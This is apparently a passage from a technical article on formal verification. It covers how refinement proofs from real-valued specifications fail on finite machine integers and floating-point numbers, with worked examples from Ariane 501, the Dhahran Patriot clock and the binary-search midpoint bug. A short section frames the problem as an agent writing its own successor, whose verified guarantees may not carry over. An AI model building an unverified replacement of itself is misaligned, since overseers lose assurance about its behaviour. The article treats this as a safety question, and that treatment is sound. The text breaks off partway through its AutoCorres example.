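# Refinement proofs from real-valued specifications to finite-precision programs, and what happens when an agent designs its successor

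## What separates real numbers from the numbers a machine computes with?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a statement of what the program must do. For a program that steers a rocket or tracks a missile, engineers usually write the specification in terms of real numbers, or of integers without an upper limit, because physics and mathematics use those numbers. But the machine stores each number in a word of fixed length, so it can represent only finitely many numbers, and the exact result of a calculation often falls between two of them or outside their range. A proof that ignores these limits can be mathematically valid without being a reliable guide to how the program will behave on the machine.

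Much of the work on closing this gap is called refinement, which means replacing an abstract description with a more concrete one, step by step. The problem becomes more complicated when the program being proved correct is the next version of the software doing the proving.

### Integers that run out

A 64-bit word has 2⁶⁴ possible states, so it can represent the unsigned integers from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1 or the signed integers from −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1, roughly nine quintillion on either side of zero. Addition, subtraction and multiplication are exact when the true result lies within the range. Otherwise the operation overflows, and the design of the hardware or programming language determines what happens.

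*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969), one of the founding papers of program verification, describes three ways to handle overflow on a toy machine whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Under the "strict interpretation", 3 + 1 has no result and the program never completes the operation, which programmers now call trapping. With a "firm boundary", 3 + 1 gives 3, the largest number available. In modulo arithmetic, 3 + 1 wraps around to 0. Real 64-bit machines do the same things on a larger scale.

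Hoare noticed that nine familiar laws of arithmetic, including that addition commutes and that multiplication distributes over it, hold for the infinite integers and for non-negative machine integers under all three ways of handling overflow. A proof that uses only those nine laws is therefore valid on any of these machines. But "x + 1 is greater than x", which is true in ordinary arithmetic, fails on all of them when x is the largest number the machine can represent. In Hoare's view, a proof that depends on how the machine handles overflow must list that behavior among the conditions for using the program.

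### Floating-point numbers

Nearly all computers represent quantities that are not whole as floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. The IEEE 754 standard has specified their behaviour since 1985. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) defines them in a form that suits proofs. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, a finite number has the value M × 2^(e − 52), where the significand M is an integer of at most 53 bits plus a sign, and the exponent e lies between −1022 and 1023. The format uses one bit for the sign, eleven for the exponent and fifty-two for the significand. The significand's first bit is always 1 in an ordinary ("normal") number, so the machine need not store that fifty-third bit.

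Double-precision numbers are not evenly spaced. Between 1 and 2 they are 2⁻⁵² apart, and the gap doubles at every power of two. From 2⁵³ upward the gap is at least 2, so the integer 2⁵³ + 1 cannot be represented exactly. Neither can 1/10, because its binary expansion never ends. Below 2⁻¹⁰²² in magnitude, the exponent is already at its minimum, so the format uses subnormal numbers, which have a constant spacing of 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴ and fewer significant bits as they approach zero. The format also has two infinities, for results too large to store, and NaN ("not a number"), for operations such as 0/0 or the square root of −7. Almost every operation on a NaN also gives NaN.

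When the exact result of an operation is not a machine number, the processor must round it. Under IEEE 754 it must return what it would get by computing the exact result first and rounding afterwards. By default it rounds to the nearest machine number, and in a tie it takes the one whose significand is even. A bound on the error follows in two lines. If the exact result t lies between 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ⁺¹, the machine numbers around it are 2ᵏ⁻⁵² apart, so the nearest is at most 2ᵏ⁻⁵³ away. Since t is at least 2ᵏ, the error is at most 2⁻⁵³ of t. Writing fl(…) for the rounded result and op for any of +, −, × and ÷, this gives the standard model of floating-point arithmetic:

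fl(x op y) = (x op y)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u and u = 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶

The constant u is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error that one rounding can make. It depends on the format.

| Format | Significand bits | Unit roundoff | Smallest normal number | Largest finite number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 2⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| binary16 (half precision) | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.6 × 10⁴ |
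| binary32 (single precision) | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| binary64 (double precision) | 53 | 2⁻⁵³ | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

Engineers use the two 16-bit formats mostly to train neural networks. Boldo and colleagues warn that the chips used for this often lack clear documentation of their arithmetic, which makes it very hard to prove anything about an algorithm that runs on them.

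The model assumes that no overflow, underflow or exceptional value occurs, a condition that is easy to forget. *Mechanizing Olver's Error Arithmetic* (Fan, Kellison and Pollard, 2025) states this assumption. Underflow is the milder problem. In double precision, the product of 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ and 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ is too small even for a subnormal number, so the machine returns zero, and the relative error is 100 percent. Analysts repair the model by adding an absolute error to the right-hand side, at most 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁵ in double precision. *Probabilistic Floating-Point Round-Off Analysis via Concentration Inequalities* (2026) uses this form, with 2⁻¹⁵⁰ for single precision. Addition and subtraction do not need the extra term, because any sum or difference small enough to underflow is exact.

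Overflow has no such repair, and the answer may not show that it happened. Boldo and colleagues relay an example in which a program computes x² divided by the square root of x³ + 1, for x = 2⁴⁰⁰. The square fits, but the cube overflows to infinity, so the program divides a finite number by infinity and returns 0. The right answer is about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. The processor does raise a warning flag, but on modern hardware a program can hardly check the flags without slowing down considerably.

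Even where the model holds, the familiar laws of algebra do not. Novices tend to assume that addition is associative, as de Dinechin, Lauter and Melquiond (2008), in *Certifying floating-point implementations using Gappa*, remark, and a small double-precision case is enough to refute it. The number 1 + 2⁻⁵³ would need 54 bits. It lies exactly halfway between 1 and 1 + 2⁻⁵², and the tie rule sends it down to 1. So

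(1 + 2⁻⁵³) + 2⁻⁵³ = 1, but 1 + (2⁻⁵³ + 2⁻⁵³) = 1 + 2⁻⁵².

Every single addition here respects the bound u. A compiler that moves the brackets has changed the program all the same.

The bound also covers only one operation at a time. When two machine numbers lie within a factor of two of each other, their difference is exact. But if both already carry errors from earlier steps, the subtraction cancels most of the digits they share and leaves the errors, which are now large relative to the result.

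### Triples, proofs and side conditions

A precondition is what must be true before a program starts, and a postcondition is what must be true when it ends. Hoare's notation P {Q} R, now called the Hoare triple, means that if P holds before program Q runs, and Q finishes, then R holds afterwards. His worked example divides x by y by repeated subtraction. The program starts with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0, and while y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. Hoare's proof needs no precondition and uses only the nine laws, so it applies unchanged to finite machine words. The triple holds even when y is zero, because the loop then never finishes successfully and the triple covers only runs that finish. Hoare listed real arithmetic among the topics the paper did not treat.

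According to the same paper, a programmer may always replace one subroutine with another that meets the same correctness criterion. Refinement theory builds on that idea.

Proofs of this kind are long and dull, and people make mistakes in them. A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. Boldo (2014), in *Deductive Formal Verification*, describes a common design in which a small kernel checks the whole proof, so a bug elsewhere in the system cannot cause a false proof to be accepted. Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and HOL Light both work this way.

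Beyond the algebra, a proof about numerical code mainly has to establish that a value stays within some range and that its error relative to an ideal value stays within some bound, as De Dinechin and colleagues note. Both are side conditions, which someone must prove or assume before a step from the reals to the machine is valid. A range precondition keeps values inside what the machine can represent, and an error tolerance is the largest distance allowed between the computed and ideal results. Two well-documented accidents show what happens without these conditions.

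### Ariane 501: a value out of range

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about forty seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to one instruction in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The instruction converted a 64-bit floating-point number, an internal value related to horizontal velocity, into a 16-bit signed integer. The number exceeded 32,767, the largest value such an integer can hold, so the conversion raised an exception and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any exception. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a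 deviation that had not occurred.

The engineers had analysed the code for overflow and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three alone, partly to keep the processor's workload under 80 percent, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a wide safety margin. That was correct for Ariane 4, the rocket that already flew with this software, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, and the source code contained no justification for leaving the variables unprotected. The Board recommended reviewing all flight software to find implicit assumptions about values and to verify the range of every variable.

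Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, attributed the accident to a missing precondition. They thought the flight would probably have been saved if the routine had stated a maximum for its input. That is plausible, but somebody would also have had to check that maximum against the new trajectory, which was the information the partners had left out.

How the program handled overflow also mattered. The calculation that trapped was needed only to align the unit before launch, and the rocket was already in flight. If the conversion had returned the largest integer instead, the wrong value would probably have done no harm. The Inquiry Board attributed the failure to the decision to shut down the processor after the error, rather than to the error itself.

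### Dhahran: an error that grew

On 25 February 1991 a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. The official account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditor of the US Congress. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as an integer. To predict where a target would appear next, the computer converted that count to a real number in 24-bit registers, which introduced an error proportional to the time since the system had last started.

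The GAO did not explain how the digits were lost. In July 1992, the computer scientist Robert Skeel showed in a short article, *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, that the figures fit a value of 0.1 cut off after 23 binary places.

- 0.1 × 2²³ is 838,860.8, and cutting off the fraction leaves 838,860.
- The stored tenth is therefore 838,860 / 2²³, or about 0.0999999046. It is too small by 0.8 / 2²³, about 9.54 × 10⁻⁸ seconds per tick.
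- In 100 hours the clock ticks 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 times.
- The total error is 3,600,000 × 9.54 × 10⁻⁸, or about 0.343 seconds.

The GAO gives 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours, and a shift of 687 metres in the area where the radar looked for the missile.

Skeel also saw that the clock error alone does not explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since the system started. If both readings are too small by one part in a million, so is their difference, and an error that size is trivial. But while adapting the system to fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine without calling it in every one of the half-dozen or so places that needed it. The program then subtracted a time converted by the old routine from one converted by the new routine, which left the whole accumulated error in the result. Skeel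 adds that there were serious doubts whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so an accurate clock might not have saved the barracks.

The system had an error tolerance, but nobody had written it down in usable form. Officials told the GAO that the system would lose a Scud once the search area had shifted by half, which happens after about 20 hours, when the clock error reaches 0.0687 seconds. For this clock, the tolerance amounts to a range precondition that the count stay below 720,000. The designers had expected the battery to run for only a few hours in one place. Four days before the attack, the Army warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero.

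### The question

In both accidents, people changed the software or its surroundings, and a previously safe assumption became unsafe. Software could one day make such changes itself. In this field, an agent is a program that chooses actions to reach a goal, and those actions can include writing other programs. Its successor is the program it builds to replace itself or to act for it, and each replacement is one generation.

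To show that a theorem about real numbers is also true of the machine that runs the program, a proof must address, among other things, ranges, error bounds, comparisons between rounded numbers, and assumptions about the compiler and the chip. That proof may not hold for a replacement that the machine writes for itself. The replacement may run longer, on other hardware or on inputs that nobody foresaw, and its small errors may add to those of every generation before it.

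## How does a refinement proof show that a program meets its specification?

Refinement extends Hoare's rule for replacing subroutines from one correctness criterion to all of them. A program P refines a program S if P meets every specification that S meets, so anyone who relied on S can use P instead. Ordinary refinement makes no allowance for results that are only close to correct.

### Weakest preconditions

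Nobody can check every possible specification one by one, so the theory needs a way to calculate. Edsger Dijkstra provided one in the 1970s. The weakest precondition wp(P, R) describes exactly those starting states from which program P is certain to finish with postcondition R true. Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock, in *Refinement*, give the rules for a small programming language:

- For an assignment, substitute the new value into the postcondition. Over the integers, wp(x := x − 1, x ≥ 0) is x − 1 ≥ 0, which means x > 0.
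- For two commands in sequence, work backwards: wp(P; Q, R) = wp(P, wp(Q, R)).
- If the program may pick either P or Q, both must succeed, so the result is wp(P, R) ∧ wp(Q, R).

Unlike a Hoare triple, the weakest precondition requires the program to finish, so for Hoare's division program it excludes y = 0.

The refinement order compares two programs by what they are certain to achieve. P refines S, written S ⊑ P, when for every postcondition Q

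wp(S, Q) ⇒ wp(P, Q).

*On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988) illustrates this with two programs that divide a number. S may halve x if x is even and may divide it by 3 if x is a multiple of 3. If x is neither, S can do anything. P halves x if x is even and otherwise divides it by 3, rounding down. For x = 6, S can give 3 or 2, while P always gives 3. For x = 7, S might never finish, while P gives 2. P refines S because it has fewer possible outcomes and works from more starting states.

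### Specifications as programs

Dijkstra's language contained only commands that a machine could run. Ralph-Johan Back added specifications to it in 1978, and Joseph Morris and Carroll Morgan each developed the idea further in the 1980s. The result was the refinement calculus, in which a specification is itself a program, although usually one that no computer can execute. Morgan's notation for it is the specification statement

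w : [pre, post]

which means: if pre holds at the start, finish with post true and change no variables except those in w. A subscript zero marks an initial value, so x : [true, x = x₀ + 1] increases x by one. When post mentions no initial values, the weakest precondition is

wp(w : [pre, post], R) = pre ∧ (∀w. post ⇒ R).

The two central laws follow from this formula.

- Weaken the precondition: w : [pre, post] ⊑ w : [pre′, post], provided that pre ⇒ pre′.
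- Strengthen the postcondition: w : [pre, post] ⊑ w : [pre, post′], provided that post′ ⇒ post in every case where pre held at the start.

A weaker pre makes the whole formula easier to satisfy. So does a stronger post, because R then has to be true in fewer final states. The clause after "provided that" is the side condition. Neither law lets a developer strengthen a precondition. A routine that works only for inputs up to 32,767, such as Ariane's conversion, does not refine one that has to work for any input.

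Another law produces executable code by replacing w : [pre, post] with the assignment w := E, provided that pre guarantees post when E is substituted for w in post. Morgan and colleagues open with an example of this, in which x := (1 + √5)/2 refines x : [x² − x − 1 = 0]. The step is valid, but it assumes that x can hold an irrational number.

The calculus also contains specifications that no program can meet, which Morgan calls miracles. An example is w : [true, false], which has to finish in an impossible state. Miracles satisfy the definition of refinement trivially, so a careless developer can reach one by strengthening a postcondition too far. This wastes time but is not dangerous, because a miracle refines only to other miracles and never to executable code. A developer can also catch the problem early by checking that each specification is feasible, meaning that whenever pre holds,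 some final value of w satisfies post.

### Why small steps are enough

Refinement is transitive because implication is transitive. If S ⊑ P and P ⊑ Q, then S ⊑ Q. This makes long developments manageable, because a proof can proceed in many small steps and still establish that the final program refines the original specification.

The other property is monotonicity. If S ⊑ P, then replacing S with P inside a larger program refines the larger program. For instance, when a command T follows S, wp(S; T, R) equals wp(S, wp(T, R)), which implies wp(P, wp(T, R)) because P refines S. Each part can then have its own proof. Monotonicity does not hold in every language. Cavalcanti and colleagues point to private attributes in object-oriented programs. An improved class need not have the same private attributes as the original, so code that uses them may stop working.

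The integer square root shows both properties at work. Given sq, the program must find the largest integer rt whose square does not exceed it:

rt : [sq ≥ 0, 0 ≤ rt ∧ rt² ≤ sq < (rt + 1)²]

Morgan and colleagues first add a variable ru and strengthen the postcondition to rt² ≤ sq < ru² and rt + 1 = ru. They then split the task in two. The assignment rt, ru := 0, sq + 1 makes the inequalities true, and a loop preserves them while it narrows the gap between rt and ru. Each pass sets rm to (rt + ru) div 2. If rm² ≤ sq, it sets rt to rm; otherwise it sets ru to rm. The loop stops when rt + 1 = ru, and since the inequalities still hold, so does the postcondition.

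Every step is correct for unbounded integers, but in signed 64-bit words the program already fails for sq = 10¹⁰. The first pass sets rm to 5 × 10⁹, whose square, 2.5 × 10¹⁹, is too large for the word to hold.

Sometimes P can replace S at one place in a program but not everywhere. *Program Refinement using a Universal Law* (Marsh, 1999) describes how to justify such a replacement. The developer proves that some condition Q always holds at that place, and then proves {Q}; S ⊑ P. Here {Q} does nothing if Q is true and permits any behaviour if Q is false. For Ariane's unprotected conversion, Q was a limit on horizontal velocity that held on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5.

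### Changing the data

These laws compare programs that have the same variables. But a specification might use a mathematical set where the program uses a list. The two then have no variables in common, so the laws don't apply.

Data refinement supplies the link with a coupling relation R(s, t), which is true when the concrete value t represents the abstract value s. The usual proof method is forward simulation, also called downward simulation. It checks that whatever the concrete program does, the abstract one could have done too, one operation at a time. Writing s′ and t′ for the values after an operation, the obligations are:

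- Initialisation: for every initial t there is an initial s such that R(s, t).
- Applicability: if R(s, t) holds and the precondition of the abstract operation holds in s, then the precondition of the concrete operation holds in t.
- Correctness: if, under the same assumptions, the concrete operation can go from t to t′, then the abstract operation can go from s to some s′ with the same output, and R(s′, t′) holds.

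Cavalcanti and colleagues use a set stored as a sequence as their example. The version below adds an operation that takes elements out again.

| | Abstract: a finite set s | Concrete: a list t |
|---|---|---|
| Start | s = ∅ | t = [ ] |
| add(e) | s′ = s ∪ {e} | if e is in t, t′ = t; otherwise t′ is t with e at the end |
| take | requires s ≠ ∅; outputs any n in s, and s′ = s \ {n} | requires t ≠ [ ]; outputs the first element, and t′ is the rest |

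The coupling relation R(s, t) holds when s is the set of elements of t and t contains no duplicates. The proof has five obligations.

1. Initialisation. The empty list contains no elements and no duplicates, so R(∅, [ ]) holds.
2. Applicability of add. Neither version has a precondition, so there is nothing to prove.
3. Correctness of add. If e is already in t, the list stays the same. So does the set, because e is in s and s ∪ {e} = s. If e is not in t, the new list has the elements s ∪ {e}, and it has no duplicates because e was not there before. R(s′, t′) holds in both cases.
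4. Applicability of take. If s is not empty and s is the set of elements of t, then t is not empty.
5. Correctness of take. Let n be the first element of t. Then n is in s, so the abstract operation could have output n and left s \ {n}. Since t has no duplicates, n does not occur in the rest of the list, whose elements are therefore exactly s \ {n}. The rest has no duplicates either, so R(s′, t′) holds.

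The last proof would fail without the rule against duplicates. From the list [3, 3], take would output 3 and leave [3], although the abstract set should now be empty.

This method goes back to a 1972 paper by Hoare. According to *Data Refinement Refined*, by He, Hoare and Sanders, Hoare used an invariant, which every concrete operation must preserve, and an abstraction function, which maps each concrete value to the abstract value it represents. Here the invariant is that the list has no duplicates, and the abstraction function maps a list to its set of elements. *Data Refinement Refined* combines the invariant and abstraction function into a single relation, which need not be a function, and allows operations to have several possible outcomes.

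### Choices made late

Forward simulation never proves a false refinement, but it cannot prove some true ones. Suppose an abstract lottery has two operations, which users always call in order. Draw secretly picks 0 or 1, and announce outputs the number and ends the round. In the concrete version, draw does nothing, and announce picks the number just before outputting it. Users cannot tell the two versions apart, so the concrete lottery refines the abstract one.

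A forward simulation cannot prove that the concrete version refines the abstract one. After draw, the concrete state must represent an abstract state in which the number is already 0 or already 1. If the number in that abstract state is 0, the concrete version may still announce 1, but the abstract version no longer can. The same problem arises with 0 and 1 swapped.

Backward simulation, also called upward simulation, starts from the end of each step. For every concrete step from t to t′, and every abstract state s′ that t′ represents, there must be an abstract step to s′ from some state that t represents. In the lottery example, the concrete state after draw may now represent both possibilities. If the concrete lottery then announces 1, the matching abstract state is the one in which the number was 1 all along.

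He and colleagues proved that the two methods together are complete, meaning that some combination of them can prove any true data refinement. Their proof builds an intermediate program that makes no choices, because it tracks every state the abstract program might be in. For the lottery, its state after draw is the set {0, 1}. A backward simulation connects the abstract program to this intermediate one, and a forward simulation connects the intermediate one to the concrete program. In practice too, a team verifying a smartcard purse for electronic money in the late 1990s found that the traditional forward rules were not enough.

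Completeness also depends on what happens when a user calls an operation outside its domain. If the domain is a precondition, as so far, anything may happen, and a refinement may enlarge the domain. If the domain is a guard, the operation cannot occur outside it, and a refinement must preserve this. *Incompleteness of Relational Simulations in the Blocking Paradigm* (Boiten and Derrick, 2010) overturned an earlier published theorem by presenting a true refinement between two small systems with guards that no combination of the two simulations can prove. The proof would again need an intermediate program, this time with states where an operation may either succeed or fail, and an ordinary system with guards has no such states.

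### What refinement does not preserve

Refinement preserves every guarantee of the form "from these starting states, the program finishes in one of those final states". The program may also have properties that the specification doesn't require. In the set example, take always outputs the oldest element in the list, whereas the abstract set allows any order. Banach, Poppleton and colleagues (2007), in *Engineering and theoretical underpinnings of retrenchment*, discuss a similar queue and ask whether its fairness was a requirement. If it was, the abstract model was incomplete as a specification, and a proof against it would not have ruled out delivering an unfair implementation to the customer.

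Secrecy is a property that refinement can destroy. Let h be a secret bit and l a variable that anyone can read. The specification

l : [h = 0 ∨ h = 1, l = 0 ∨ l = 1]

lets l be either bit and does not connect it to h. The assignment law nevertheless accepts l := h as a refinement, since h is 0 or 1 and the postcondition asks for nothing more. The refined program publishes the secret. Weakest preconditions describe what each run is certain to achieve, but secrecy is a matter of comparing runs: an observer should see the same range of results whichever value h had.

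Refinement can lose randomness in the same way. A program that always returns zero is a valid refinement of a specification that allows any 128-bit key, because the specification doesn't require the key to be chosen at random. The definition also doesn't limit running time or memory use, except that the program must finish eventually. A developer who needs any of these properties has to state it separately and use a stronger relation that preserves it.

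### From specification to LLVM code

Real programs generate far more obligations than anyone would want to check by hand, and published algorithms contain mistakes that are easy to miss. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) mention an algorithm whose pseudocode had an omission that showed up on only one of 78 benchmark models. They used the Isabelle Refinement Framework, a library for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which has a small kernel like those of Rocq and HOL Light.

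A program in the framework either fails or produces a set of possible results. If the abstract program fails, any concrete program refines it, just as any implementation satisfies a specification whose precondition is false. Otherwise, a concrete program refines the abstract one through a relation R if R relates every concrete result to some result that the abstract program allows. When both programs represent data the same way, R is equality.

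The user starts with a specification, such as "find a fixed point of this function", and replaces it with an iterative algorithm. Later steps choose data structures, such as a compact table for a matrix that is mostly zeros. A tool called sepref then translates the program into LLVM, an intermediate language that compilers also use for C and Rust. Sepref turns lists into arrays and natural numbers into 64-bit integers, if suitable representations are available and the numbers fit, and proves a refinement theorem for the translation. Refinement is transitive, so this theorem and the proofs of the earlier steps together show that the LLVM program meets the original specification.

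The resulting code can be fast enough for practical use. Earlier projects verified two graph algorithms down to LLVM and put them into mcsta, a program that analyses systems with random behaviour, where they ran about as fast as the unverified versions. Kohlen and colleagues extended the framework to floating-point arithmetic to verify a numerical algorithm that computes the probability of reaching a given state.

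## Why can machine words not simply refine integers and reals?

No coupling relation makes a fixed number of bits refine the unbounded integers, so no tool could drop sepref's condition that the numbers must fit in those bits. For the reals, the relation fails in the middle of the range as well as at its ends.

### More values than words

Suppose a counter starts at 0, inc adds one to the count, and read outputs it. An implementation that keeps its whole state in one 64-bit word has 2⁶⁴ possible states. A run of 2⁶⁴ calls to inc passes through 2⁶⁴ + 1 states, including the initial one, so some word must occur twice, once after i increments and again after j. The output of read depends only on the word, so any number it can output after i increments it can also output after j. The specification allows only i in the first case and only j in the second, so that number is wrong in at least one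 case.

This pigeonhole argument does not depend on the choice of coupling relation, so neither a cleverer encoding nor a switch from forward to backward simulation avoids it. An implementation that stops with an error also fails to refine the specification, because the abstract operations always finish.

The argument requires an operation that reveals the value. A counter that outputs only whether the count is even refines to a single bit, even though infinitely many counts share each value of that bit. *Formal Program Development with Approximations* (Boiten and Derrick, 2005) makes the same point with a bounded and an unbounded adder. If addition is the only operation, the two are equivalent because no user can observe a difference. If there is also an operation that outputs the total, a user can distinguish them in three steps: initialise, add, output.

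The difference can also take a long time to appear. Boiten and Derrick describe a buffer that holds 256 items and ignores further insertions when full. A user needs at least 514 calls, 257 insertions followed by 257 removals, to distinguish it from an unlimited buffer.

### The largest word

Under the obvious coupling relation, in which a word represents the unsigned integer it encodes, forward simulation fails when the counter holds the largest word, 2⁶⁴ − 1. The abstract inc has no precondition, so applicability requires the concrete inc to succeed at this value. Correctness then requires a result that represents 2⁶⁴, and no word does. Of Hoare's three ways of handling overflow, trapping violates applicability, while staying at the largest number and wrapping round to 0 both violate correctness. Banach and Poppleton, in *Retrenchment*, conclude from this dilemma that there is no sensible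 refinement relation between the two kinds of natural number.

A developer could write the limits into the specification instead, but this quickly lengthens the description of the system. *Retrenchment and the Mondex Electronic Purse*, by Banach, Poppleton and colleagues, returns to the smartcard purse whose verification needed backward rules. The verified model gave each purse unbounded transaction numbers and an unbounded log of failed transfers. On the real card, the numbers were bounded and the log had room for about five entries. These two limits alone split the description of each operation into at least four cases, only one of which is the case of most interest, where everything fits.

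### Why "equal" and "close" both fail for reals

Machine words can represent every integer within a limited range, so integers are a problem only when a value falls outside it. Limiting the range is not enough for the reals, because there are infinitely many even between 0 and 1, and a machine word can represent only finitely many of them.

Suppose the inputs are machine numbers, and let the coupling relation be that the machine number f exactly equals the real number x. The correctness obligation requires this relation to hold after each operation. A single addition or division can break it, since double precision cannot represent the result of 2⁵³ + 1 or 1 ÷ 10 exactly.

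The obvious remedy is to accept any f within some distance ε of x. If f is within ε of x and g is within ε of y, then

|fl(f + g) − (x + y)| ≤ |f − x| + |g − y| + |fl(f + g) − (f + g)| ≤ 2ε + u|f + g|

where the last term is the rounding error of the addition itself, barring overflow. The obligation asks for ε, and the proof delivers 2ε and a little more. Rounding is not even the main culprit. Take ε = 0.25, x = y = 1 and f = g = 1.25. The machine computes 2.5 without any rounding, and the result is 0.5 away from the ideal 2.

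For multiplication, the distance can be larger, up to ε(|x| + |y|) + ε². With the same ε and x = y = 1,000, the product can be off by 500.0625. Division can also violate applicability. If x = 0.25 and f = 0, then f is within ε of x, but the machine divides by zero where the exact result 1/x is 4.

"Within ε" is also not transitive. With ε = 0.25, the number 1 is close to 1.25 and 1.25 is close to 1.5, but 1 is not close to 1.5. Ordinary refinement is transitive, which allows a long development to proceed in small steps. If each of k steps moves the result by up to ε, the final program can be kε away from the specification, even if each step is valid under its own relation. These errors have to be added up separately, because the ordinary rules of refinement do not track them.

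Kohlen and colleagues had this problem with their probability algorithm, which computes a lower and an upper bound on the true answer. Over the reals, the two bounds end up less than ε apart. The machine version rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which widens the gap, so the team left the ε limit out of the verified specification and proved only that the true probability lies between the two computed bounds.

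Their coupling relation, "f is at most x", is transitive, and arithmetic preserves it for non-negative numbers when the machine always rounds down. Kohlen and colleagues excluded negative numbers because multiplication can break the relation. For example, −2 is a lower bound for 1, but (−2) × (−2) = 4 is not a lower bound for 1 × 1. The relation also doesn't limit how far f can be below x, so 0 is a valid lower bound for every probability.

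### Range preconditions and the midpoint bug

For integers, the first repair is to attach a range precondition to each operation. Lammich (2019), in *Generating Verified LLVM from Isabelle/HOL*, gives the rule for subtraction. If two n-bit words represent the integers a and b, and

−2ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ a − b < 2ⁿ⁻¹,

then machine subtraction produces a word that represents a − b. With the condition in place the pigeonhole argument no longer applies, because only finitely many values need a word.

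A developer cannot assume such a condition, because refinement never allows a stronger precondition than the specification had. The condition must either follow from what is already known at that point in the program or be added to the specification, where anyone who relies on the program can see it.

Binary search shows what happens when nobody does either. The algorithm finds a value in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range of positions where it could be, and each pass computes the midpoint (lo + hi)/2, rounded down. Jon Bentley proved a version correct in the textbook *Programming Pearls* and tested it. Two decades later, Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that it had a bug. Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, had the same bug for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

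Let lo = hi = 1,500,000,000 in 32-bit signed arithmetic, where the largest number is 2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647.

- The true sum is 3,000,000,000, which is too large.
- Java wraps it by subtracting 2³² = 4,294,967,296, which gives −1,294,967,296.
- Half of that is −647,483,648, and the program tries to read the array at a negative position.

The missing precondition is lo + hi ≤ 2³¹ − 1. Both positions are smaller than the array's length n, so their sum is at most 2n − 2, and the condition holds whenever n is at most 2³⁰, roughly a billion. Bloch remarks that arrays of that size were inconceivable when Bentley wrote the book but common at Google by 2006.

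A better repair is to rewrite the midpoint as lo + (hi − lo)/2. Over the integers, this equals the original formula because lo is a whole number, so adding it before or after rounding down gives the same result. Over machine words, the new formula doesn't overflow when 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, which the loop's invariant and test already guarantee. In that case, hi − lo lies between 0 and hi, and the final result lies between lo and hi, so every intermediate value fits. Without that condition, the new formula could overflow too. For example, if lo were −2,000,000,000 and hi were 2,000,000,000, hi − lo would be too large.

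*Checking for overflows, revisited once* (Cuoq, 2012) suggests the more general trick of computing intermediate values in a wider type, so that only the final conversion needs a range proof. The table applies this trick to the midpoint.

| Midpoint in 32-bit arithmetic | What the proof must establish |
|---|---|
| (lo + hi)/2 | lo + hi ≤ 2³¹ − 1 |
| lo + (hi − lo)/2 | 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi |
| convert lo and hi to unsigned, add, then halve | lo and hi are not negative, so the sum is below 2³² |
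| add in 64 bits, halve, convert back | the result fits in 32 bits, which holds because it lies between lo and hi |

The unsigned version must convert the numbers before adding them. Bloch's first fix for C added them while they were still signed, so the sum could still overflow, and a reader pointed out in 2008 that the C standard leaves the result of a signed overflow undefined.

Bloch concluded that programs need testing as well as proof. But Bentley had tested the program, and exposing the error would have required an array of more than a billion elements. Bentley's proof was correct for integers, but a proof about 32-bit words would have failed at the midpoint calculation.

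### How tools carry the conditions

Lammich refined binary search with sepref, using the safe formula. The abstract program asserts that the two positions lie within the list, and sepref needs that assertion to prove that nothing overflows. The final theorem requires only that the list be sorted, because the coupling relation, which represents a list as an array with a 64-bit length, already bounds the list's length.

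In other cases the bound remains as an explicit condition in the theorem. Lammich's string search, which looks for one text inside another, is correct provided that their combined length is below 2⁶³. Kohlen and colleagues' rule for adding an element to the end of a list requires the list to be shorter than 2⁶³ − 1, because the new list is one element longer and sepref stores lengths in signed words, whose largest value is 2⁶³ − 1. When they combined this operation with one that halves a number, which cannot overflow, sepref proved a theorem for the combination with the same length condition. The theorem is false without this condition, but the condition is harmless in practice, since a list that broke it would fill more than nine billion gigabytes even at one byte per element.

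AutoCorres works in the opposite direction. It starts from existing C code and produces a more abstract program, with a proof in Isabelle/HOL that the C code refines it. Greenaway, Lim and colleagues, in *Don’t Sweat the Small Stuff*, added "word abstraction", which replaces machine words with unbounded numbers and inserts a guard wherever the replacement would be wrong. For unsigned 32-bit variables l and r, the C expression (l + r) / 2 becomes two abstract steps:

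1. guard: l + r ≤ 2³² − 1
2. return (l + r) div 2

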